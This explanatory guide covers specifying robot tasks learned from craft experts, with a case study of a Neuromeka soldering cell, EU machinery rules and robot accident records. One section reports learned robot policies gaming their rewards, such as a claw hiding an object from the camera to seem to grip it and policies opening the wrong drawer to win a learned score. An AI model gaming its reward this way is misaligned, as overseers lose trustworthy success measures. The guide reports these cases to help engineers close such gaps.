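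Besides an objective, constraints and a completion test, each step needs a fallback, which is what the robot does if it cannot pass the test. It might try again, put the part aside, or stop and call someone. The table shows an invented entry for one step in polishing a tap.

| Part | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Remove the scratches from the neck in as few passes as possible | Interview, and comparisons of finished taps |
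| Constraints | At most 12 N. Within 10 mm of an edge, at most 6 N and 2° of tilt | Demonstrations, and one correction near an edge |
| Completion test | After wiping, the camera finds no scratch under either of two lamps | The polisher's verdicts on 200 photographs |
| Fallback | After four passes, put the tap aside and call the polisher | Interview: a scratch that deep is usually a casting fault |

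The last column helps when someone wants to change a value. If a manager asks for 8 newtons near the edges to save time, the engineer can see that the 6-newton limit is based on a single correction and test higher forces on scrap taps.

Fallbacks matter because small failure rates add up. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the robot completes the job about 90 per cent of the time. If it can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 99.9 per cent. But the robot will retry only if the completion test detects the failure.

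Checks also take time, so the engineer has to choose where to put them. The best place is just before a fault becomes hidden or expensive to fix. For example, the robot should check the tap for scratches before plating.

Some steps may be better left to people. *Robotic capabilities framework* (Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2025) offers a vocabulary that workers and engineers can use to discuss which parts of a job to give to a robot. The team tried it with roboticists and students, so it is still unclear whether it would help in a craft workshop.

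### Choosing a method for each kind of knowledge

No single method provides all the knowledge the specification needs. Based on the separate studies described so far, the table matches each kind of knowledge with the method that seems to draw it out best.

| What the engineer needs to know | Best method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the steps | Hierarchical task analysis | Covers only the job the analyst studied |
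| Decisions and rare cases | Interviews about difficult incidents | Experts leave out decisions they make automatically |
| Cues, such as a sound or the look of a surface | Task decomposition, then samples that the expert sorts into good and bad | The robot may have no sensor for the cue |
| Movement and force | Demonstrations | The recording equipment can change the technique |
| Trade-offs, such as scratches against heat | Inverse reinforcement learning, using parts that separate the two | Cannot find a feature that nobody listed |
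| Good values for a few machine settings | Pairwise comparisons | Uses up parts, and misses faults the expert cannot perceive |
| How to recover from the robot's own mistakes | Takeovers | Too slow for sudden damage |
| How good is good enough | Samples reviewed by someone who knows the customer | The customer's standard can change |

When two methods give different answers, the engineer should find out why by testing on real parts. Suppose a polisher reports pressing lightly near edges, but recordings of the polisher guiding the robot show 10 newtons everywhere. The polisher may be wrong about the technique, or the weight of the robot's arm may have changed how the polisher pressed. Having the polisher do a few edges by hand, with a tool that measures force, would show which explanation is right.

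### The Neuromeka soldering cell

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot cell that does one complete job on a working electric-motor production line. Kim, Nguyen and their colleagues all work for Neuromeka, the South Korean robot company that built the cell and runs the line. The robot picks up a motor, sets it on a fixture, pushes three cables into holes in the motor's circuit board and solders them. A skilled worker used to do this by hand. The cables bend, the gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm, and cheap depth cameras cannot reliably see such thin, shiny parts.

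An ordinary program runs the steps in a fixed order and starts the next one when it receives a success signal. The robot replays taught movements for the predictable parts and uses learned control for only three steps, which correspond to the parts of a specification as follows.

| Step | Objective | Constraint on movement | Completion test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line up with a motor before gripping it | The three holes face the wrist camera | No tilting | The next correction would be under 0.5 cm and 0.5° | None described |
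| Insert a cable | The cable is fully in the chosen hole | No rotation | The policy's estimated chance of success exceeds 95% | If the load on the fixture is too high, back off 2.5–4 mm and retry. If time runs out, take a new cable |
| Bring the iron to the joint | The tip is where the cable meets the hole | No rotation | The same 95% rule | None described |

The engineers added the load sensor under the fixture late, after they found that a stuck cable looked almost the same on camera as an inserted one. They needed a force measurement to tell the two apart.

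An operator demonstrated the steps with a 3D mouse. The team used about 8 minutes of data for picking up motors, 20 for inserting cables and 4 for bringing the soldering iron to the joint, plus 9 minutes of video to train software that finds the holes. These recordings came at the end of more than a year of development, during which the team rejected several other designs, including the reinforcement learning method of Luo and colleagues. That method had worked well on other assembly jobs, but here it often converged on poor solutions, and its trial and error repeatedly damaged soldering iron tips and cables.

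The cell captured only part of a solderer's skill, because the learned control brings the iron to the right place but does not detect when the solder has flowed properly. Kim and colleagues do not say how the team chose the heating time or the amount of solder, or whether an experienced solderer gave the demonstrations.

### Output compared with experienced workers

The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, excluding three stoppages, one caused by a jammed solder feeder and two by the operator forgetting to load cables. The average cycle took 159 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for three experienced workers.

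The 159 seconds also leave out the time the robot lost by slowing or stopping for people. Dividing the full running time by 108 gives 172 seconds per motor. Kim and colleagues project that the robot would overtake a worker after about an hour, because workers at the factory take a ten-minute break every hour. That projection uses the 159-second figure. Over an eight-hour shift, the three rates give

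- worker with breaks: 24,000 s ÷ 141 s ≈ 170 motors
- robot without interruptions: 28,800 s ÷ 159 s ≈ 181 motors
- robot at its actual pace: 28,800 s ÷ 172 s ≈ 167 motors.

The robot therefore produces about as much as one worker. The larger benefit is that the worker is free for other tasks, since the cell needs loading and unloading only every 12 to 15 minutes. The same person used to run the previous machine, solder the motors and test them in sequence, which took about 319 seconds per motor. Kim and colleagues estimate that each motor would take 160 to 176 seconds with the three tasks running side by side. They expect this to raise the output of the whole line by only about 5 per cent, because most of the work on a motor happens elsewhere.

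### Why other methods gripped the motor at the wrong angle

Kim and colleagues compared their controllers with two more general methods. One was ordinary imitation learning from full camera images. The other was π0.5, a large model pretrained on many robot tasks, which the team trained further on the same small amount of data. In 150 trials per task, Neuromeka's controllers succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, and both general methods did worse.

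Both methods could reach and grip a motor reliably, but they often held it at a slightly wrong angle. The grip is secure, so the error causes trouble only when the robot sets the motor down and the holes are not where the next step needs them. Kim and colleagues explain that the methods settled on a view of the motor that was good enough for gripping but did not meet the requirement for the motor's orientation.

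The training data probably contributed. An ordinary demonstration mostly shows the arm travelling towards the motor, with only a few images of the final adjustment. To train its own controller, the team put the arm in the correct position first and then moved it around at random while the camera recorded. The software labelled each image with the movement that would take the arm back:

a = s_t⁻¹ s_0

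Here s_0 is the correct position and orientation of the gripper, s_t is its position and orientation when the camera took the image, and a is the movement from s_t to s_0. If the gripper was turned 12° too far, the label includes a turn of 12° back, so every image provided training data about the angle. In use, the controller makes a correction, takes another image and repeats this until the remaining correction is tiny.

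The instruction to the large model was "grasp the motor", which doesn't specify the orientation. A fuller instruction might not have helped, because changing the wording in a separate soldering test did not make the model go to a different hole. The engineer can instead include the orientation in the completion test, so that the robot closes its gripper only when the three holes are in the right place.

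The comparison favours Neuromeka's design, since the team had developed it for this job over many months. With hours of data instead of minutes, the general methods might have learned the right angle too. But few factories would want to collect that much data for a single step when one clearly stated requirement can replace it.

### Two insertions that ended too early

The run included 324 cable insertions, three for each motor, and two failed. In both cases, the cable caught on the edge of the hole. The robot kept pushing and bent the cable until it snapped into the hole, which made the cable and gripper vibrate. For a moment the cable was fully inserted, so the completion test passed and the program stopped the insertion. The cable then settled only partly in the hole and came loose later. The operator found both faults during routine testing and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

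The problem came from how the completion test was trained. The software labelled the last 0.4 seconds of each demonstration as a success, so the policy learned to recognise how a finished insertion looks at one instant. A worker would also want the cable to stay in, but the test did not require that. The specification should have defined success as "inserted and at rest" rather than just "inserted".

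After the run, the team changed the rule to require the success signal to last 0.5 seconds. Three such waits add 1.5 seconds to each motor, or about 1 per cent of the cycle. In later tests, the new rule caught every premature ending that the team provoked. The wait must outlast the vibration, so the engineer should recheck it if the factory changes to a springier cable.

A completion test can also pass too late. Before the run, the policy sometimes failed to detect that a cable was inserted, and the team corrected this with extra DAgger demonstrations in which the cable stayed fully inserted. An engineer should therefore count both early and late passes when testing a completion rule, because a change that reduces one can increase the other.

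Kim and colleagues report the result as a success rate of 99.4 per cent, which is 322 out of 324 insertions. Customers buy motors, however, and one loose cable spoils the motor. If the two failures fell on different motors, the rate per motor is

106 ÷ 108 ≈ 98.1 per cent.

The two failed joints were almost certainly on different motors, because the published photographs show both on black cables and each motor has only one black cable. At 167 motors per shift, the robot would produce about three faulty motors a day, although two failures are too few to give a reliable rate. The shared colour may be a coincidence, since two random failures would match about one time in three, but it still gives the engineer a reason to examine the black cable and its hole first.

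The team later added checks for eight kinds of problem, including missing cables, poor lighting and a jammed solder feeder. The weakest check is for unsoldered joints. After soldering, the robot releases the clamp and the test for full insertion runs again. A soldered cable stays slightly raised and fails the test, but an unsoldered one drops back into its hole and passes, so a pass indicates a fault. This check had a detection rate of only 78 per cent in 60 trials, and Kim and colleagues therefore still have the operator inspect the motors at each unloading.

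### What the acceptance tests leave out

The factory tests robot-soldered motors the same way as its other motors. The operator hangs a 2.5 kg load from the soldered cables for one minute and looks for cracks or a loose joint, then measures the electrical resistance between each pair of cables. To compare the robot's soldering with human soldering, the company also asked 50 people to judge the appearance of six motors.

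| Test | What it can find | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Load | A joint that is very weak or already cracked | Whether the joint will survive years of vibration and heat |
| Resistance | A broken connection or a short circuit | A small extra resistance in one joint |
| Appearance | An untidy or uneven joint | Strength, and faults inside the hole |

The resistance test can miss a poor joint because it also measures the motor's windings. Suppose the windings between two cables should measure 500 milliohms and the factory accepts 475 to 525. A poor joint that adds 10 milliohms would pass, although it might warm up in use and get worse.

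For the appearance test, the company chose two motors soldered by the robot and four soldered by different workers. All six had passed the load and resistance tests. Fifty participants, who did not know which motors the robot had soldered, each picked the two that looked best. Of these, 28 picked both of the robot's motors and 22 picked one, which gave the robot 78 of the 100 votes. Random choices would have given it about 33.

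Kim and colleagues calculate a probability of about 4 in 10²⁵ that random voting would favour the robot this strongly. This shows that people liked the robot's two motors, but all 50 people judged the same six motors. If the robot's joints were generally no better than the workers', its two motors would still be the two best-looking of the six one time in 15. A company that wants to compare the robot with its workers needs more motors, because adding judges does not make up for a small sample of motors.

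The judges were also company staff, not experts, and their listed jobs include engineering, sales and finance but not soldering. The questionnaire showed them a picture of a good joint, so they may have just looked for the closest match. An experienced solderer might notice a dull surface or scorched board that they overlooked. Two of the four human-soldered motors received no votes, which fits the company's view that people's joints vary more, but four motors are too few to measure how much more.

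The tests could not show whether better-looking joints are stronger, because every motor judged on appearance had already passed the other tests. To find out whether appearance is a useful acceptance test, the engineer could ask several solderers to compare pairs of joints, including some faulty ones, and then cut the joints open to see which are sound. If the solderers prefer the sound joints, a camera inspection system trained on their judgments would be worth having. If not, appearance matters only if the customer will see the joints.

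### Limits that experts should not set

Soldering experts can decide how a joint should look and how much solder it needs, but they should not decide how fast the arm may move when someone's hand is near it. They do not learn from soldering how hard a robot can hit someone without causing injury, and the speed limit also protects colleagues who had no part in setting it.

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, and its current edition dates from February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool and the cell. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, describes the main changes. Part 2 now limits the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person, and distinguishes between pushing a hand aside and trapping it. It also requires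 a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot to 250 mm/s or less. Each safety function has a default grade for how reliably it must work, and the engineer can depart from that grade only after a more detailed risk assessment.

In the European Union, the legal basis is about to change.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | The 2025 editions of both parts became harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive |
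| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive, and the Directive's list of harmonised standards ends |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline by which new requirements for high-risk AI in machinery must apply |

Authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the new robot standards to the list of harmonised standards, and it repeals that list from 20 January. The new Machinery Regulation needs its own list, and according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's machinery expert group, the Commission described publishing the first one as a priority in April. An engineer who will finish a cell after 20 January should check whether ISO 10218 is on the new list. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains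 that the requirements for AI will also come through the Machinery Regulation, because a law that took effect in July 2026 removed most machinery from the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), treats a factory that builds a robot cell for its own use as the manufacturer, so the factory must assess the risks itself. It must first try to remove each hazard by design, then add protection against any hazards that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training.

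Several of the Regulation's rules affect robots that learn from experts. A robot that can change its own behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. A polisher's corrections may therefore retrain the policy, but they must not be able to raise the speed limit, so that limit belongs in a separate controller. The Regulation also directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which is a reason not to rely on an expert who watches the robot all day and takes over when it makes a mistake.

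Experts still have an important part in the risk assessment, because the manufacturer has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and the people who do the job know best what that might be. A solderer could say, for example, that everyone reaches in to straighten a bent cable without stopping the machine.

### Neuromeka's safety monitor

The Neuromeka cell has no fence. A laser scanner monitors the area, and a neural network estimates which parts contain a person or another obstacle. The robot stops if something enters its work area and slows to 70 per cent of normal speed if something comes near. In a replay of data from ten motors, these stops and slowdowns added about 9 per cent to production time, compared with 23 per cent for a simpler system that stops whenever anything comes within 20 cm of the table.

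Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and have not had it certified. A company that wanted to sell a similar cell in the EU under the new Regulation would have to work out how the law classifies it. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Neuromeka's network does not keep learning during use, and the Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A device that detects people is on a second list in any case. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes*, a manufacturer can approve its own product on that list only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

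The company did compare the robot's movements with published limits on the energy of an impact. At the reduced speed, the faster arm could hit someone with 0.295 joules. This is below the limits for the hand (0.49) and chest (1.6), but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11). Because energy grows with the square of speed, meeting the face limit would mean slowing to

70% × √(0.11 ÷ 0.295) ≈ 43% of normal speed.

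Kim and colleagues consider contact with the face unlikely because the arm works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below most people's heads. But someone who bends down to inspect a joint would put their face at that height. The calculation also assumes a blunt impact in which the person can move away, so it does not cover a trapped hand or a burn from the soldering iron. Before choosing the speed, the engineer should watch the operators at work and ask whether they ever lean in to inspect a joint.

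## How missing requirements cause danger and waste

A robot can meet its whole specification and still spoil a part or hurt someone if the specification omits a requirement that an expert would have included. At Neuromeka, for example, the completion test checked that a cable was in its hole but not that the cable had stopped moving. Specification gaps arise in four main ways, and the table gives an invented example of each.

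| Gap | What the expert does without mentioning it | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | A welder moves on quickly over thin plate to limit the heat | Stays until the joint is full | The plate buckles |
| Stand-in that departs from quality | A sealer checks that the bead sticks | Lays a bead of the right width on oily metal | The bead peels off in use |
| Unstated range of conditions | A fitter feels a new fixture shift and checks the bolts again | Uses the settings for the old fixture | The bolts are loose |
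| Unstated duty | A grinder stops when the wheel sounds wrong | Finishes the program | A damaged wheel spoils the batch or breaks |

The type of gap determines the remedy. An omitted constraint needs a limit, and a poor stand-in needs a better measurement. For an unstated range, the engineer has to write down the conditions under which the settings are valid. A missing duty needs a trigger, such as a change in sound, and a fallback.

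Many failures have causes other than a missing requirement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with much larger risks, argues that investigators should work out whether a failure arose in specification, learning or execution before blaming the objective. It also argues that an omission matters only if pursuing the written goal can lead to behaviour that breaks the intended requirements. In a factory, an engineer can first check whether the robot did what the specification required. If it did and the result was still unacceptable, the specification is missing a requirement. If the robot broke a written requirement, the cause is more likely to be a sensor, the control software or the training. If someone could reach a moving robot that should have been fenced off or switched off, the guarding failed.

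### Robots that score well and fail

Robot-learning experiments provide the clearest evidence of missing requirements, because researchers know exactly what they rewarded. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The software learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only seemed to be holding it. The people judging had only one view, whereas a craft worker would turn the part over or look at it from the side.

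Replacing the person with an image classifier creates a similar weakness. *ConRFT* (2025), which uses such a classifier to train robots, warns that an arm may settle in a position that the classifier wrongly classifies as successful. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that practice takes the robot into states unlike any in the classifier's training images. Preventing these errors in advance would require examples of failure from every possible state, so in that paper the robot asks a person about a modest number of new states during training.

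*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the HIL-SERL team) measured how such a score can mislead an engineer. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a unit whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained some policies on the score from Robometer, a general-purpose model that estimates from eight images whether an attempt succeeded. For comparison, they trained others on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then tested policies of both kinds on a real arm, with 120 trials per row of the table.

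| Training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: right drawer | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on a score | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score, corrected | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

"Wrong drawer" means the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one. With Robometer's score, these failures nearly tripled on the real arm. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise and concluded the training was working.

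Both outcomes can rise together because of how training shifts a policy. If the software also penalises the policy for straying from its starting point, the best new policy satisfies

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score/λ),

where λ sets how strong that penalty is. Suppose the robot starts with 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong drawers and 69 per cent other failures, mostly attempts that achieve little. Suppose also that successes and wrong drawers earn the same high score, which doubles their weight relative to the other failures. The weights become 34, 28 and 69, which gives 26 per cent successes and 21 per cent wrong drawers. Training has turned feeble attempts into confident ones, some of them at the wrong drawer.

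Robometer also looked accurate before training. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54 per cent, little better than guessing. The overall figure stayed high because most of the failures were feeble attempts, which were easy to recognise. Robometer's published training method treats an attempt as complete, and ends it, when the estimated chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. In one set of drawer attempts, this test judged 73 per cent of the successes and 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer failures complete.

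To correct the score, the researchers redrew the images, returning every object to its original place unless the instruction named it. The robot then got no credit for moving the upper drawer, and the extra failures disappeared.

The experiment's reward also did not require the robot to leave the other drawer alone. A person asked to open one drawer would do this without being told. Even with the simulator's accurate record, the share of attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm further open rose by 5.0 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 9.6). Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, so in some attempts the robot must have opened both drawers and still counted as successful. In a wiring job, the same omission could let a robot push a neighbouring cable aside to reach its own.

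### Settings that suit only the old conditions

A requirement that is right when the engineer writes it can become wrong when something else in the factory changes. Learned objectives have this problem when the demonstrations are too narrow. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person wants the robot to keep liquids away from anything that water can damage, but the robot may learn to avoid laptops instead, and might then carry the coffee over a bare circuit board.

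Honda reported a factory problem to the US road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V424* (2026). Its Alabama plant had introduced a new pallet to carry the rear subframe, part of the structure under the car. Nobody had properly checked the settings of the bolt-tightening equipment with the new pallet, and the equipment applied too little torque. A sampling check on the production line caught the problem 18 days after the first affected vehicle, and the plant went back to the old pallet the same day. Honda recalled 3,933 sport utility vehicles because the subframe could come partly or completely off. It knew of no injuries.

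The filing supports treating the unstated range of conditions as one of several causes, since Honda also blamed poor greasing, a badly adjusted gearbox in the tightening equipment and a badly adjusted clamp on the pallet. The filing does not mention a robot, but the lesson still applies to robots, because a fitter with a hand wrench might notice that a bolt feels different on a new pallet, while a machine keeps using the same setting. The specification could therefore name the pallet for which each setting is valid and require a torque check before production with any other pallet.

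The conditions can also depend on other workers. Before a robot welds a ship's plates together, shipfitters hold them in place with tack welds. NSRP's *Simplified Precision Welding Technique* (2025), a report from the US shipbuilding research programme, explains that shipfitters use the same hand-held equipment for tacks as for production welds, so the tacks are often larger than the finished weld should be. The robot welds over them and makes them larger still, and someone then has to reduce the weld to the right size. This may happen even when the robot follows its program perfectly, because the program was written for smaller tacks.

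Telling the shipfitters to make smaller tacks may not be enough. According to NSRP, two earlier projects developed automatic tack welders, but neither was adopted because the shipfitters did not want them. The engineer should find out what size of tack the shipfitters can make comfortably, then either design the robot's weld around it or have the robot reject tacks above a set size. The report does not give the number of oversize tacks or the cost of correcting them, so the potential saving is unclear.

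### The duty to stop and find out why

Besides carrying out the steps of a job, experts stop when something seems wrong, look for the cause, and call someone if they cannot find it. An interviewer who asks how to grind a casting may never hear about this, because on most days nothing goes wrong.

Many robot arms do have a stopping rule, a "protective stop" that halts them when they meet an unexpected force. *Ignoring Robot Stops*, from the robot maker Universal Robots, warns against programming the robot to acknowledge the stop and carry on automatically, since nobody will then see that it happened. The company regards daily protective stops as a sign of a badly designed application. It gives no figures, and it has some interest in blaming the application rather than the robot. But the reasoning is sound, because an expert stops to find out what is wrong, and a program that restarts the robot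 without an inspection skips that step.

The first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, shows that a robot can keep working when any human colleague would stop. According to Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept working. Nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes. This brief account does not establish whether the robot lacked an instruction to stop or a sensor that could have detected the collision. It also does not explain why the worker was within reach, which is a question of guarding.

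### Deaths and injuries

Official accident records list many robot injuries but do not attribute them to missing craft requirements. Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise made direct contact with the person. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, including 12 while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area around traditional industrial robots, and shutting down and locking off the power before any unusual work.

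Two other collections of accidents have similar patterns. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 accidents in severe injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2015 to 2022. It recommends better guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and calls for more detailed accident descriptions. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analyses 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019. About 46 per cent happened while the robot was operating, typically when someone was removing foreign material or checking a product, and another 43 per cent happened during maintenance.

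Lee and colleagues classify unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 accidents, or 64 per cent. This classification can make an accident look more like the worker's fault than it was. If a machine jams ten times a shift and the target allows no time for a shutdown, reaching in is unsafe behaviour, but whoever designed the job also encouraged it. Lee and colleagues also reviewed three companies' risk assessments and found that none had considered operators' personal characteristics.

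A specification gap could most plausibly contribute to these injuries by giving workers a reason to enter the machine. At a cheese manufacturer in February 2024, a palletizer, a machine that stacks boxes, crushed an operator who may have gone in to straighten a crooked box (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine* reproduces the official summary). Someone stacking boxes by hand straightens a crooked one without thinking. If the machine could not do the same, the operator had a reason to go in. However, the summary does not state this, and locking off the power would have prevented the death whether or not the machine could straighten boxes.

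Other records are unambiguous. In March 2021, a worker lost a finger at a robotic welding station that had no light curtain, a sensor that stops a machine when someone reaches through a beam (The Machine Record's *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture*). Missing guarding caused the injury, and a better description of the weld would not have prevented it.

The records therefore strongly support improving guarding and shutdown procedures, but they are only weak evidence that specification gaps caused deaths. They don't rule out such gaps, because short accident summaries seldom explain why the machine had jammed.

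### Defects with other causes

Recall filings describe causes in more detail, and some apparent specification gaps turn out to be other problems. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V054* (2026), a robot that tightened bolts on car seats lost synchronisation with its torque tool and loosened bolts that were already tight. The requirement was correct but the robot did not meet it, so this was a control fault. The acceptance test may also have had a gap, since the supplier added a torque inspection afterwards. The 2026 recall also occurred because frames that the supplier had reported as scrapped ended up in 32 cars.

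Ford's recall of 23 vehicles involved the computerised carts that workers at its plants use to check and repair bolted joints. The carts could record a repair as "Passed" although nobody had tightened the joint, which Ford attributed to a coding error in a software update (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V550* (2026)). The case resembles using a poor stand-in for the real goal, but Ford had specified the right requirement and the software falsely recorded that it had been met. A robot that relied on the same records would also have passed loose joints.

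It is unclear whether a missing requirement caused a third recall. Subaru's welding robots in Indiana missed some spot welds near the central door pillar because of "improper software programing", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18V-508* (2018). The filing does not establish whether the engineer's list left out those welds, which would be a specification gap, or the list was complete and someone coded it wrongly. IEEE Spectrum's *Coding Error Sends 2019 Subaru Ascents to the Car Crusher* reported that all 293 recalled cars would be scrapped, but Subaru's filing estimates that fewer than 1 per cent had the defect, and only those were to be destroyed.

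### Waste that passes inspection

The best figures on waste come from shipyard welding, although they describe human welders rather than robots. Caccese, Kihl and colleagues (2012), in *Overwelding and distortion control for naval surface combatants*, report that welds with a required leg of 5 mm typically average 8 mm. (The leg is the length of the weld along each plate in a corner joint.) Welders make them larger to be sure of passing inspection, which more than doubles the heat input and distortion.

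The welders have good reason to be cautious. *When welding goes wrong*, a study of past weld failures by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that 21 per cent had caused injuries and 11 per cent deaths. Poor or undersized welds were among the most common defects. A welder who is unsure will add metal, because a weld that is too small can kill someone, while one that is too large only costs money.

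The cost rises faster than the welder may realise. The cross-section of a corner weld is roughly a triangle with two equal legs, so its area is

A = leg² / 2.

A 5 mm weld has a cross-sectional area of 12.5 mm², and an 8 mm weld has 32 mm², or 2.56 times as much. The larger weld uses about 150 grams more steel per metre. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2011) calculates that a leg a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm) too large adds between 43 and 124 per cent to the filler metal, depending on the intended size.

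The oversized weld passes inspection, but it uses extra wire, electricity and welding time, and it buckles plates that another team later has to straighten, often with a flame. NSRP expects smaller welds to reduce repairs and remove the need for this straightening. The people who pay for the straightening may not know that a weld approved by their own inspectors made it necessary.

A robot would make this waste more consistent. If it learned from these welders' demonstrations and its acceptance test required a leg of "at least 5 mm", it would lay 8 mm welds and pass every time. The missing requirement is an upper limit, which a welder may not mention because no inspector has ever rejected a weld for being too big.

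Companies tend to notice danger sooner than waste because a loose bolt can lead to a recall or an injury claim. Subaru found its missing welds five days after it built the first affected car, and Honda took 18 days to find its loose subframe bolts. By contrast, Caccese and colleagues found in 2012 that most shipbuilding specifications still used a 1980s method of choosing weld sizes, which contributed to excess welding. This comparison is informal, since companies have to report dangerous defects but not wasted wire. Some dangerous defects also last a long time. The affected seat frames went into cars from April 2023, but the supplier began torque inspections only in January 2024.

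### When the specification asks too much

The naval welds also show the opposite error, keeping a written requirement after the reason for it has gone. Part of the excess came from yards applying weld sizes from the 1980s to ships made of much thinner steel. A robot will follow such a requirement without the doubts a welder might have.

Copying an expert too closely has the same effect. Skilled shipyard welders consistently add the extra 3 mm, so imitation learning would reproduce it, even though it serves the inspection rather than the joint. Before an engineer copies a habit, it is worth asking the expert what would go wrong without it and testing the answer on scrap parts.

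Some work habits are dangerous. Common accidents in the Korean data included those in which workers removed foreign material without properly stopping the robot. If an engineer times such a worker and sets the robot's cycle to match, the cycle will leave no time for a proper stop, and the shortcut will become an unwritten part of the specification.

Cautious limits can also make a robot too slow. Suppose a polisher thinks 12 newtons is safe. One engineer takes off 20 per cent for sensor error, another takes off 20 per cent for worn pads, and a manager asks for 20 per cent more to be safe. The limit is now

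12 × 0.8³ ≈ 6.1 newtons.

If the depth removed per pass is proportional to force, a job that took four passes now takes about eight. Each reduction seemed reasonable, but nobody checked their combined effect. The specification should record the expert's original figure and each margin separately, so a later engineer can see which margins overlap.

Too many stopping rules can weaken the duty they are meant to enforce. A grinding robot with a microphone might stop whenever the wheel sounds unusual. If it handles 500 good parts a shift and wrongly stops on 2 per cent of them, the 10 false alarms will take half an hour to check at three minutes each. An operator who has checked ten undamaged wheels will be tempted to program the automatic restart that Universal Robots warns against, and the robot will then also restart when a wheel is cracked. A less sensitive alarm that people still investigate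 may protect them better.

Safety limits need different treatment from quality limits. Better sensing can reduce the time lost to protecting people, as Neuromeka's safety monitor did. If the cell is still too slow, the engineer can fence off the robot or redesign the job, but should not raise a speed limit that protects someone's hand. The engineer can experiment with a limit on polishing force, because the worst result on a scrap part is a bad finish.

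## Finding missing requirements before and during production

An engineer can look for specification gaps on paper, then in simulation or guarded trials (with the robot fenced off and working on scrap parts), and finally in production. Gaps found on paper are the cheapest to fix, but some gaps appear only when the robot handles a part nobody thought of.

### Review by an outside expert

Experts who help write a specification tend to mentally fill in its gaps without noticing, so the engineer should also show it to an expert who didn't help write it. Someone from another workshop, or someone who handles the part afterwards, is less likely to share the first expert's habits. In the shipyards that lay oversized welds, another welder might approve the specification, but the person who straightens the buckled plates would have a reason to object.

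The reviewer should list every reason for rejecting a part before reading the specification, because it may limit the reasons they think of. The engineer then checks whether the specification covers each reason. After reading the specification, the reviewer can answer a harder question: "How could a tap pass all these tests and still be one you would send back?"

Two reviewers who work separately also give a rough idea of how many gaps remain. Suppose one finds 8 gaps, the other finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's gaps, so the second reviewer's 6 are probably about half of the total:

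8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

Together the two reviewers found 10 gaps, which leaves about 2 still to find. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. The true number of gaps is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones and miss the same difficult ones.

### What experts say, do and prefer

By this stage the engineer has interviews, recordings and comparisons, often from the same person. The engineer can find gaps before the robot moves by putting these side by side for each requirement. The table shows invented results for a polisher.

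| Requirement | Says | Does | Prefers, with labels hidden | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force near an edge | "Very light" | 6 N | Taps polished at 6 N | Nothing: write 6 N |
| Number of passes | "Four" | Four, but six on rough castings | Castings with six passes | The condition "rough casting" is missing |
| Stroke direction | "Makes no difference" | Always along the spout | Taps polished along the spout | The polisher may be using a cue without knowing it |
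| Haze underneath | "None at all" | Stops while a little remains | No preference | The written limit may be too strict |

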